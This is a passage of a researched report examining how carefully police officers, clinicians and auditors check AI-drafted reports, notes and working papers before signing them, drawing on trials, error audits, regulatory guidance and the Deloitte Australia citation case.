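The study also offers evidence about supervisors, who read the report after the officer signs it. Reviewers would have approved only about 22% of the reports as submitted, whether or not AI had helped write them. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on completeness, as one would expect when the software hears the incident but can't see it. The ACLU takes some comfort from the ratings, arguing that even if other people are fooled by AI prose, experienced police managers "are not". But a supervisor's doubts protect the defendant only if the supervisor sends the report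 back, and the reviewers were no more likely to send back AI-assisted reports than the others.

Draft One reports scored higher than reports officers wrote themselves in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*. Twenty-four outside experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated 118 reports from 1 to 5 without knowing how officers had produced them, with two experts reading each report. Officers had written half the reports themselves, and had edited and submitted Draft One narratives for the other half.

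| Quality rated | Officer only | Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. The experts did not rate accuracy. They did rate completeness, and the scoring guide had them count missing details, but they had no footage to compare with the reports. They could notice that a report on a traffic stop didn't give the car's speed, but not that it left out a denial they had never heard. Axon says its calibration of the software ensures that narratives "remain factual and reliable", but the experts could not confirm this.

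The way Axon selected the reports may also have affected the scores. It began with 200 officer-only narratives, chosen at random from a three-month period, and 80 written with Draft One in the same period. It kept those that ran from 150 to 1,200 words and dealt with certain types of incident, which left 59 of each. All of them came from customers who had volunteered to let Axon use their data. Departments and officers presumably chose whether to use the AI, whereas in Manchester officers were assigned to use it at random. If better writers were keener to try the tool, or officers saved it for simple calls, that alone could explain the higher scores.

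Axon (2024) reported in a blog post that its racial bias studies found no statistically significant difference between races in the number of mistakes and omissions. This comparison doesn't show whether the number of mistakes was low or high.

The two studies agree more than their sponsors' summaries suggest. Neither found much difference in overall quality. Axon's experts preferred Draft One's terminology, while Adams's text analysis found AI-assisted reports harder to read. These findings can both be true, because Adams also found that supervisors' ratings were unrelated to a report's readability. Experts may simply like the sound of formal prose.

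### What happened when departments tried the tools

In 2024 Scott Galloway, the police chief in Lafayette, Indiana, said that all his officers could use Draft One on any kind of case and that it had been "incredibly popular", according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024). The department later spent seven months testing Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in the boxes on a report, such as names and addresses. In emails that Forbes obtained through a public records request, one officer wrote that Form One didn't save time and that "it has inaccuracies that I will have to edit". Others said it got names and number plates wrong even when they were clear in the footage. A form that used to take one officer 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

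These emails are evidence that some officers do check their drafts, since they caught errors and were annoyed about having to fix them. But names and number plates are the easiest details in a report to check, because the officer can look at the driving licence or the car. The officer has nothing as convenient to compare a reported conversation with. The emails also come only from officers who noticed a problem, so we can't use them to estimate how often officers miss errors.

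Officers in Fort Collins also found that Draft One worked badly in the noisy downtown bar district, so they must have read those drafts. But an Oklahoma City sergeant told the AP that his AI-written report was "100% accurate", although it contained a fact he didn't remember hearing. He may have checked the recording, but if he didn't, he was trusting the draft over his own memory.

Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it, Techdirt reported. As in Manchester, an analysis there found that it saved no time. Manchester also dropped the product, partly because of the price. Adams says on the RTI International podcast that the quote for Draft One alone was about 11% of what the department had left after paying its staff. Both decisions were based largely on time and cost, so they give little indication of whether the signed reports were accurate.

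Officers piloting Draft One in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of a report's narrative themselves, according to Fradella and White. That figure is the low end of a range, and it is compatible with careful review, because an officer who compares a good draft with the video and finds nothing wrong will change nothing. The edit rate, which is the share of a draft's words that the signer changed, is a weak measure of review for the same reason. Correcting the Australian draft would have taken a handful of words, and an officer could have rewritten a third of it to suit his style and still left the false threat in place. To judge from the 10% how carefully Warren's officers reviewed their drafts, one would need to know how many errors those drafts contained.

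Hertfordshire Constabulary, a British police force north of London, made checking part of its procedure. It interviewed victims of domestic abuse by video and used an AI tool called ADA to turn the audio into a witness statement. The officer checked the statement and had to agree on the final version with the witness before the witness signed it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, found small errors and omissions in the AI's statements, some of them fabrications, along with words that witnesses don't normally use. Experienced officers wrote better statements without the tool. The extra quality checks used up some of the time the tool saved, and Adams, as quoted by the ACLU, puts the net effect at 18.5 more minutes per incident.

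Review seems to have happened in Hertfordshire, and it was expensive. The person whose words the AI had summarised also read the summary before anyone relied on it, an advantage that American arrest reports lack because suspects don't get to correct the officer's draft. Even so, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that officers are unlikely to fix errors in a transcribed interview, because they won't remember the whole conversation and comparing the transcript with the audio takes too long. The paper adds that Hertfordshire has stopped using its transcription tool, which also drafted reports.

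### The departments' case

Departments that use these tools say that the AI writes only a first draft and the officer remains responsible for the report. In Wheat Ridge, Colorado, the software prompts officers to add their own observations and has safeguards meant to make them review the text, according to CBS News. Some departments have switched such safeguards off, as a later section explains. Dowd (2026), a retired police chief, accepts in *Your officers are already using AI for reports* that an officer facing a blank screen at two in the morning will want the help, but holds that the officer must read every line and take responsibility for the result.

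Some evidence supports the departments. Officers noticed the frog in Utah, the false threat in Australia, the missing details in Oklahoma City and the wrong number plates in Lafayette. But they noticed most of these during tests or pilots, when they had a particular reason to look for mistakes.

Departments can also point out that reports written without AI had flaws too. According to Jotwell, officers have long reused stock paragraphs, changing only the names, dates and a few other details. An officer who pastes in last month's description of a drunk driver can certify something false without any help from AI. The fair comparison is therefore between signed reports written with AI and signed reports written without it. The only randomised evidence on this is the blind study, in which the two kinds scored about the same on overall quality but the AI-assisted reports scored worse on accuracy.

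The ACLU of Oregon thinks the departments' account is idealized. It calls it "just a fact" that many officers won't review their drafts, because the software's errors are rare enough that officers become complacent. This is a reasonable prediction, and the podcast's police veterans share the worry, but no study has measured how many officers skip the review.

Adams says decades of research show that officers follow department policy even when they disagree with it, so he rejects the more fatalistic view that they will do as they like whatever the rules are. They changed how they handled drunk driving and domestic violence when law and policy changed. Yet by his informal count, only about half of the agencies whose officers attend his lectures at the FBI's National Academy have any policy on language models. A rule about reading is also harder to enforce than one about arrests. A sergeant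 can see whether an officer made an arrest after a domestic call, but not whether he read the draft, unless the software logs what he opened and for how long.

Being responsible for a report gives officers a reason to read the draft, since a defence lawyer may one day question them about every sentence. Quinn says one of the worst outcomes would be an officer answering, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." But nearly all convictions come from guilty pleas, so officers will rarely have to say in court how carefully they read a draft.

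## Do clinicians review the notes they sign?

Researchers can study doctors' review more easily than police officers', because hospitals and scribe vendors often keep the machine draft and can compare it with the note the doctor signed. These comparisons show that doctors change most drafts before signing, so they must at least look at them. But it seems that nobody has yet measured what share of the errors they catch in everyday practice. Most studies count either the errors in the drafts or the edits doctors make. (A later section covers experiments that plant errors in drafts on purpose.)

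### One hospital system that measured errors and edits

Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an ambient scribe at UC Davis Health, an academic hospital system in California. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors who had volunteered to try it used it to draft 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each doctor to grade 20 drafts from their own visits. Most graded fewer, so the results cover 356 drafts, about 5% of the total.

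The doctors checked each draft for fabrications, omissions, "accidental inclusions" and bias. An omission was anything the draft left out that the doctors would have put in their own note. An accidental inclusion was something people said that the draft got wrong, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Bias meant content or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients.

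They then rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram, for instance, scored 2. Wrongly recording that a patient had diabetes scored 4, and wrongly saying that a patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, scored 5.

The doctors found omissions in 18% of the drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, accidental inclusions in 9.3% and bias in four drafts. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error rated 4 or 5. The paper calls the other 337 "free from significant errors". That is generous, because the errors rated 3 include a false statement that the patient was on methadone, an opioid often prescribed for addiction. If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained an error that could have done serious harm.

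Because of technical problems, the scribe's vendor could supply edit rates for only 960 notes. In the median note, the doctor changed 9.0% of the words. Doctors signed 143 notes (14.9%) without changing anything. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another.

The study doesn't show how many errors these edits removed, because the doctors graded the drafts but nobody graded the signed notes. The vendor reported the percentage of words changed, but not which words. As with police reports, counting corrections requires the source, the draft and the signed version. St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne collected all three during a four-week trial in its emergency department in 2025, according to *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*.

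The error count also comes from the doctors whose review is in question. A doctor who misses an error when signing a note probably wouldn't report it in a survey either. So the 5.3% is best read as the share of drafts with a serious error that doctors notice when asked to look.

### Unedited notes and heavily edited ones

The edit rate is as weak a measure of review for doctors as it is for police officers. In the UC Davis sample, 68% of the drafts got a perfect score. If the drafts outside the sample were similar, a careful doctor could have signed about two thirds of all drafts unedited. Doctors left only 15% unedited, so those notes don't necessarily show carelessness.

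Other studies report different rates. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reported that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no editing. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how they edited. The largest group, about 85% of them, left only 5.5% of note sections unchanged. A single section should go unchanged more often than a whole note, so these clinicians seem to have edited much more than those who reported on the 494 notes. The difference could reflect worse drafts, fussier clinicians or more careful reading.

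A high edit rate is just as ambiguous. The ear, nose and throat doctors at UC Davis gave all 26 drafts they graded a perfect score. Yet in the 21 notes from their specialty that had an edit rate, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times the figure for family doctors. They were evidently rewriting drafts they considered accurate, and a doctor who edits for style can still miss a wrong dose.

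Looking at what doctors change is more informative. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 713 edited passages, 40% had changes to tests, procedures or other orders, 30% to symptoms, 27% to medication and 26% to diagnoses. (An edit could fall into several groups.) Only about 7% had changes to tone or how certain the note sounded. One draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed "one pump" to 500 mg.

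A clinician has to read the line to make that correction, so this is good evidence that clinicians often read at least part of the draft closely. But the researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited. They also compared the drafts with the final notes, not with recordings of the visits, so they couldn't count the errors that clinicians left in.

Many of these edits probably weren't corrections. For a companion study, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at the same institution. Seventeen talked about correcting inaccuracies, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. But 25 talked about billing, legal or evidential requirements, and 26 about making the note shorter or more professional. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of saying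 the patient didn't have it, as protection in case the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Because that edit changes a clinical statement, a researcher comparing the draft with the final note could easily mistake it for the correction of an AI error.

Editing can also make a note worse. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) searched drafts and final notes for 251 terms that may stigmatise patients. About 21% of draft sections contained at least one, and the proportion rose after editing because clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them. A word search can't judge whether a term was fair in context, but the result suggests that edits shouldn't be assumed to improve a note.

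### How many errors the drafts contain

If scribes hardly ever made mistakes, it would matter less whether doctors read the drafts. Estimates of how often they do vary widely.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro and colleagues turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a junior doctor read the physician's while one of two commercial scribes drafted a note. The junior doctors then checked the resulting 44 drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%).

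Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five staged visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians to compare the notes they wrote. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, according to UW Medicine. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reported that the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was especially large in a case of low back pain, where people scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. Two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both patient and clinician wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

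The veterans study measured quality and didn't count errors. It also scored the scribes' drafts before doctors had edited them, so it can't show how good the edited notes would have been. The scoring scale was unreliable in an earlier study of 220 emergency department notes, where the scores from two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07. The veterans study used six raters per note, which should reduce the noise, and noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 23 points.

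*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of mistakes in AI-drafted notes. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. They took 102 of the consultations from existing collections of British and American visits and wrote the other 40. AI models searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible mistakes. A filter removed the less important ones, leaving 5,898. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. After this check, 618 mistakes remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

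Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations after telephone calls, when no examination could have taken place. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording didn't pick up the patient's answer to a question about allergies, and the note listed an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

| Study | Notes | Who judged them | Share with an error |
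|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, any error rated 1 or higher | 356 from real visits | The doctor who saw the patient | 32% |
| Taylor and colleagues, errors rated 4 or 5 | The same 356 | The same doctors | 5.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 from scripted visits | Junior doctors who had read the script aloud | 70% |
| Fox and colleagues, strict standard | 565 from recorded and invented visits | AI models told to reject doubtful errors | 31.3% |
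| Fox and colleagues, lenient standard | 115 of the 565 | An AI model told to keep anything worth correcting | 96.5% |

The last two rows show how much the error rate depends on the standard. Fox and colleagues had one of the models review the same possible errors again in a fifth of their notes, changing only the instruction. The model now had to keep any error, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A difference in strictness could therefore explain the whole gap between the lowest and highest figures in the table, even if all the scribes were equally good.

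It is hard to say which standard a doctor would use. Two clinicians judged all 13 of the errors they reviewed that the strict models had rejected to be genuine, which suggests that doctors are closer to the lenient standard. But they accepted 45 of the 46 errors that the researchers showed them in total, so they may have been inclined to agree.

Definitions matter most for omissions, because it takes judgement to decide whether a missing fact belonged in the note, while anyone with the transcript can check whether a dose is wrong. Omissions made up 83% of the errors from one of Biro's scribes and 54% from the other, but only 23% of the errors that Fox's strict models confirmed. Those models also didn't count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note, even under the wrong heading.

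Staged visits can overstate or understate the rate. Fox's scribes had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented a name or a sex that a hospital's system would have filled in. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowers the rate from 31.3% to 24.8%. But real visits are longer and messier than the ones in these collections, which may raise the rate.

Studies also measure error rates differently, some per note and others per sentence. Fox and colleagues cite a large study, with links to a vendor, in which doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If each note has 30 sentences and fabrications are spread randomly among them, about 36% of notes contain at least one, which is comparable to one note in three.

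Doctors' own notes contain mistakes too. In another vendor's study, raters found fabrications in 31% of AI drafts and 20% of doctors' own notes on the same visits. This suggests that the AI drafts were worse, but by less than the 31% alone would imply. It also suggests that the raters counted some things as fabrications that most doctors would accept.

### Why omissions are hardest to catch

Human review can remove most errors of some kinds. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in health care, cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In many hospitals a professional transcriptionist corrects dictated text before the doctor sees it, so the doctor's own reading may account for only part of the improvement. A doctor who dictated a note also knows what it should say, so a misheard word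 is easy to notice.

Biro and colleagues explain that omissions are harder to notice than false statements, because the doctor has to recall what is missing rather than just recognise an error on the page. If the draft leaves out a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned on her way out, the note will still read well, and the doctor will catch the omission only if she remembers the remark.

By the time a doctor signs a note, her memory of the visit will often have had time to fade. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians with a scribe took a median of 17.3 hours to close the record of a visit, which normally includes signing the note. This was down from 24.4 hours before they got the scribe, but a quarter of visits still took more than 57 hours. By the next morning, a doctor may have seen 15 other patients. The UC Davis doctors graded their drafts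 a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, so they were probably better placed to notice omissions than many doctors are when they sign.

Doctors do catch some omissions. One clinician in the Irvine interviews said, "I'm usually adding pertinent negatives that I feel the AI did not catch", meaning symptoms the patient said they did not have. This is easier when the doctor asks every patient the same questions, because she knows which answers to look for. She has no such checklist for a remark that only one patient made. Fox's scribes also made omissions that a doctor might notice from the rest of the note. One recorded the patient's account and the doctor's advice for gastroenteritis but never named the condition.

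A doctor who relies on an interpreter may be unable to check the draft from memory, because he knows only the interpreter's version of what the patient said. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* staged visits in which the interpreter made mistakes, and tested whether two scribes repeated them. When the mistake concerned the patient's words, one scribe carried it into the note in 8 of 10 cases and the other in all 10. If a patient mentions that she doesn't hear well and the interpreter leaves it out, a doctor who doesn't speak her language can't catch the omission by reading the draft, and would have made the same omission if he had written the note himself.

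AI checkers also have trouble spotting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox's audit, tested models that read the transcript and the note and flag problems. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. They did better when made to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission.

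### Whether doctors have time to read

Hospitals buy scribes partly to save time, which raises the worry that clinicians save it by spending less time on review. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (April 2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five American academic institutions with 6,772 who didn't. Adopting a scribe was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time.

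Scribes cut these clinicians' documentation time by about a tenth, from about 160 minutes for every eight hours with patients to more than 140. If they saw 20 patients in those eight hours, they saved about 48 seconds a visit and still had around seven minutes to document each one. Reading a 500-word note takes about two minutes, so on these figures the average clinician has enough time to read the draft and check a few details.

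Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved more than the average, 27.3 minutes, but only about a third of those with a scribe used it that much. At most of the institutions, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, so those who did may have differed from the others to begin with. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time checking documentation, answering patients' messages or following up test results, but they didn't measure how clinicians used it.

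Records of activity in hospital software provide slightly more direct evidence. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* looked at 164 emergency clinicians who wrote some notes with an AI scribe and some without. Their active editing time was about the same for both, a median of 19.2 minutes with the scribe and 18.4 without. Across the whole study, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note. They may have used the time saved on typing to check the draft, but as in the Manchester police trial, the timings alone can't show that.

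Another emergency department study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, did find a time saving. Scribe use was associated with 72.6 fewer seconds of documentation per patient during the shift and 9.1 more seconds after it.

Two studies timed how long clinicians worked on the AI's draft. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, primary care clinicians spent an average of 15.2% of the consultation's length revising the AI's note, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute visit. That is long enough to read a short note once, but not to replay much of the recording. Clinicians in a simulation described in *For the record* took longer, averaging 4.5 minutes a draft.

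TechTarget warns that doctors could lose this time if employers expect them to see more patients because they have a scribe. None of the five institutions in Rotenstein's study required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe, and clinicians who adopted one saw only about one additional patient every two weeks.

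## What does an auditor's sign-off mean when AI drafts the working papers?

An audit working paper can have three or four readers before it goes on file, whereas a doctor's note is usually read only by the doctor who signs it. The extra readers should give auditors more chances to catch an error in an AI draft, but usually only the person who prepared the paper has seen what it describes, such as a warehouse.

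### Who signs, and after doing what

The preparer signs for the test she did. A more senior colleague reviews her working paper and may send it back with questions. The engagement partner runs the audit and is responsible for the team's work.

In the United States, the main standard on working papers for audits of public companies is *AS 1215*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those companies' auditors. Under an amended version that takes effect on December 15, 2026, the team must finish its testing, and the partner and everyone else with a supervisory role must finish their reviews, before the firm releases its opinion. Amendments described in a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator, clarify that the partner must exercise "due professional care" in supervision and review.

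An engagement quality reviewer, an experienced auditor from outside the team, also examines how the team reached its most important conclusions and whether the evidence supports them. The firm can't release its opinion until this reviewer approves. Finally, the firm signs the opinion.

Everyone above the preparer works mostly from documents. If her AI tool writes that she counted 412 pallets when she counted 312, the manager can compare the number with the company's stock records and will probably notice the error. But if the tool writes that she opened a sample of boxes to check their contents when she didn't, the manager has nothing to compare that sentence with. Every later reviewer can miss it too, because reviewers check whether the paper supports its conclusion, and with the false sentence in it, the paper does.

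### What a working paper has to show

Under AS 1215, the papers must clearly show that "the work was in fact performed" and record who performed it, who reviewed it and when. They must also contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded.

The standard gives an example of the detail required. An auditor who tests a sample of sales invoices can record that she started with invoice 452 and took every 40th one after it. A stranger could then pull invoices 452, 492 and 532 and repeat the test, which he couldn't do if the record said only "we tested a sample of invoices and found no exceptions".

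Audits of private companies in the US follow a similar standard from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body. That standard also requires more than initials. Goldman, Landes and Mayes explain that a sign-off on a list of planned tests may show who did a test and who reviewed it, but ordinarily won't meet the other requirements.

AS 1215 doesn't require a person to write the audit documentation, so an AI-drafted memo can comply if it is true and detailed enough to follow. A model may be more reliable than a tired junior auditor at including the purpose of a test and the source of the evidence.

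A detailed working paper used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had done the work, because inventing 40 plausible invoice numbers and amounts takes a person almost as long as looking at 40 invoices. An AI-drafted paper is weaker evidence, because a language model can write a detailed account of a test in seconds, whether or not anyone carried it out. A reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the text, such as the count sheet, copies of the invoices or a log of which files the software opened.

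Omissions cause a different problem. The working papers must include any information "the auditor has identified" about significant matters that contradicts her final conclusion. If a model summarizes 60 contracts and leaves out a refund clause that undermines that conclusion, the auditor may never identify it. She could then comply with the rule and still sign a paper that omits the most important fact.

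### Who is the preparer?

If a junior auditor counts the pallets and a model turns her notes into a memo, she is still the preparer in the ordinary sense, because she did the work and can check the memo against what she remembers. A police officer can do the same with an AI-drafted report of an arrest he made.

AS 1215 requires working papers to show who "performed the work", which is less clear if software matches 5,000 invoices to the ledger and writes up the result. The junior may only have uploaded the files and looked at the exceptions, yet the paper will have to carry her name. For a related kind of engagement, the PCAOB says the papers should indicate which "engagement team member(s)" performed the work. Its *AS 2101* refers to team members who are partners, principals, shareholders or employees of a firm, and a language model is none of these.

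An accurate working paper would say that the software matched the 5,000 invoices and that the junior checked, say, 40 of the matches herself. By initialing it, she would then certify something she knows. Without that explanation, a reviewer could reasonably take her initials to mean that she had compared all 5,000.

In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) distinguishes between tools that perform audit procedures and other tools, including those that "create first drafts of workpapers". For a tool that performs procedures, the guidance suggests that the audit file should explain what the tool does, which version the team used, what data or prompts went in and how the team used the results. The file may not need to mention a drafting tool, provided that an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the opinion without knowing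 that the team used the tool.

So a British working paper drafted by AI can look the same as one that an auditor typed. The FRC's reason is that too much documentation takes time from work that would improve the audit. This is fair when the auditor did the test and checked every sentence. But a manager who doesn't know that a model wrote the paper has no particular reason to ask whether anyone did the test.

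### What firms and regulators say about checking

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) summarised conversations with audit firms whose clients together made up most of the US stock market by value. Some firms let staff use generative AI for administrative documents and for first drafts of audit-related memos and presentations. Others didn't allow it for audit procedures because they worried about confidential data and unreliable output.

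Some firms told the PCAOB's staff that their policies on supervision and review hadn't changed. The person who used the tool was still responsible for the work, and supervisors were expected to apply "the same level of diligence" as before. But the same diligence may not catch the same share of errors in an AI-drafted paper. A manager who has worked with a junior for two years knows that she is careful with numbers but weak on leases, so he checks her work on leases more closely. He can't rely on that knowledge when a model wrote the text.

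These were the firms' own descriptions from the early days of the technology. American rules have been slow to catch up. The PCAOB changed its standards on technology-assisted analysis in 2024, but the amendments did not focus on AI-specific matters (Federal Register, 2024). In November 2025 Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, said that "Technology is not waiting on us" and that firms needed guidance on documentation and quality control (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). A year later the guidance was still only planned, listed on the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page under the heading "Use of Super Intelligence".

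The AICPA was the first to act, issuing a practice aid in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid covers companies' use of AI in their accounts and auditors' use of it in their work, and that it warns AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen their controls and supervision.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) gives the most detailed advice on review. This non-binding guidance recommends that reviewers have the expertise to spot a bad output, know the tool's typical faults and watch for automation bias. They may also need to form their own view first, for instance by listing the risks they see in a company before comparing their list with the AI's.

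Two imaginary cases in the guidance show how much the auditor's check can vary. In one, a tool summarises a company's board minutes and cites the passage behind each point. The auditor must still read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. This check is about as strong as possible, but it limits how much time the tool can save.

In the other case, a tool reads a company's sales contracts, scores each one for risk and selects those above a threshold for the auditor to test. Nobody has to check each score. The auditor considers whether the results as a whole fit what she knows about the company, and the tool refers a contract to her when its confidence is low. If it selects 60 contracts out of 1,000 but misreads a refund clause in one of the other 940 with high confidence, she may well never open that contract.

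That isn't necessarily worse than an ordinary audit, in which the team would also leave most of the contracts unread. The FRC argues that a firm can accept some errors from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to catch a serious misstatement. But the auditor's sign-off then depends heavily on tests of the tool that a central team ran before the audit began. By initialling the papers, she certifies that she used an approved tool properly and tested the contracts it selected, but she has to trust that the tool is accurate.

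The firm in the first case requires the auditor to read the minutes partly because it doubts that current models are consistently good enough to do without her. The FRC leaves open the possibility that a better system would justify a lighter review. Models have improved since March, so firms may already be asking whether the auditor still needs to read the minutes.

### How well auditors review

There is little direct evidence about how carefully auditors check AI drafts. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, says inspectors haven't caught up with the use of AI in audit files, partly because inspections run about a year behind and early use was mostly for productivity tasks. It also says the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) plans to review generative AI at Britain's eight largest audit firms.

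Review was imperfect before AI. Goldman and colleagues report that extra checks on private-company audits often found auditors, and the outside accountants reviewing their work, relying on spoken explanations instead of written ones. Even if a junior auditor truthfully says they checked something, nobody can confirm it three years later without a written record. In April 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned the firm Adeptus Partners and one of its partners for violations related to supervision, review and quality control, according to the PCAOB's *All Preparer Updates*.

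Auditors can also trust AI too little. In a 2022 experiment, *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted an estimate in a company's accounts. They told some auditors that the evidence came from a human specialist at their firm, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. Those who thought it came from the AI proposed smaller corrections to the estimate. If the AI was right, their scepticism would have left more of the error in the accounts.

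The experiment tested how auditors weigh an AI's number that conflicts with the client's account, which is a different task from proofreading a memo. An auditor who accepts the number has to argue with the company's finance director, while accepting a tidy draft that says everything is in order leads to no such argument. The same auditor could therefore trust AI too little when weighing the number and too much when reviewing the draft.

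Reviewers may also become less able to spot errors. In *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, a 2026 speech, a PCAOB board member points out that junior auditors have traditionally learned judgement by doing basic tests under supervision. If AI takes over those tests, people who have never done them will have to review the results. An auditor who has counted stock in a warehouse knows that people skip the pallets at the back, but she would probably not learn that from AI-written count sheets.

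### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-documented failure at a large accounting firm involved consulting work, not an audit. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte through a government panel for management advice. Deloitte was to review the rules and computer system that the department applies to people who must meet conditions to receive welfare. The final report was dated July 4, 2025.

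In August a journalist told the department (DEWR) that a welfare academic had found a significant number of errors in the report, according to emails it released. The report cited books and articles that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

Deloitte (2025) told Australia's finance department in a letter on September 2 that, after finishing the review, its team had used generative AI for "publishing related tasks". The team gave the software a list of sources and draft citations to complete and format, and had it shorten a summary of a court case. Shortening the summary may have introduced the false quotation, although the letter doesn't say so.

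These tasks can introduce errors, though they look low-risk because the analysis was already finished. Completing a citation means supplying missing facts, and a language model can easily supply a plausible title for a book that nobody wrote. The same could happen in an audit if someone used AI to tidy a memo after the manager had reviewed it.

In its letter, Deloitte says that the team had been trained to check AI output against the sources, and that people reviewed it before use. The review "corrected some errors" but missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if somebody read the text without looking up the references. A library catalogue search for each book would have exposed the false titles in minutes.

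The department published a corrected version on October 3 with more than a dozen errors removed, according to Region, a Canberra news site. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of its A$440,000 fee, about 22%. Officials gave the refund figure at a Senate hearing, and it appears in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The finance department admitted at the same hearing that it had learned of the errors from the press.

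Reviewers of an audit file have some protection that reviewers of the Australian report lacked, because a working paper should identify the invoice or contract behind each test, and a reviewer can ask to see it. But the Australian report also cited its sources publicly, and its errors were found only because a reader who knew the field recognised that some of those sources were wrong. Most working papers are never read outside the firm, so their errors are less likely to be caught that way.

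## Why do people miss errors in a draft they were told to check?

Deloitte had trained its team to check AI output against the sources, but its reviewers still let through references to books that didn't exist. Doctors in a simulation also missed errors. For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The doctors could edit a draft, rewrite it or send it as it was. Between 65% and 75% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited.

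In a simulation, roughly 30% of the doctors changed something in a faulty draft but left the error in. They were editing the text, so not bothering to open it can't be the whole explanation. The simulation was small, and the doctors had never met the patients, so they had no memory of a visit to compare the draft with, as a doctor signing a note on her own patient would.

### When a machine has already answered

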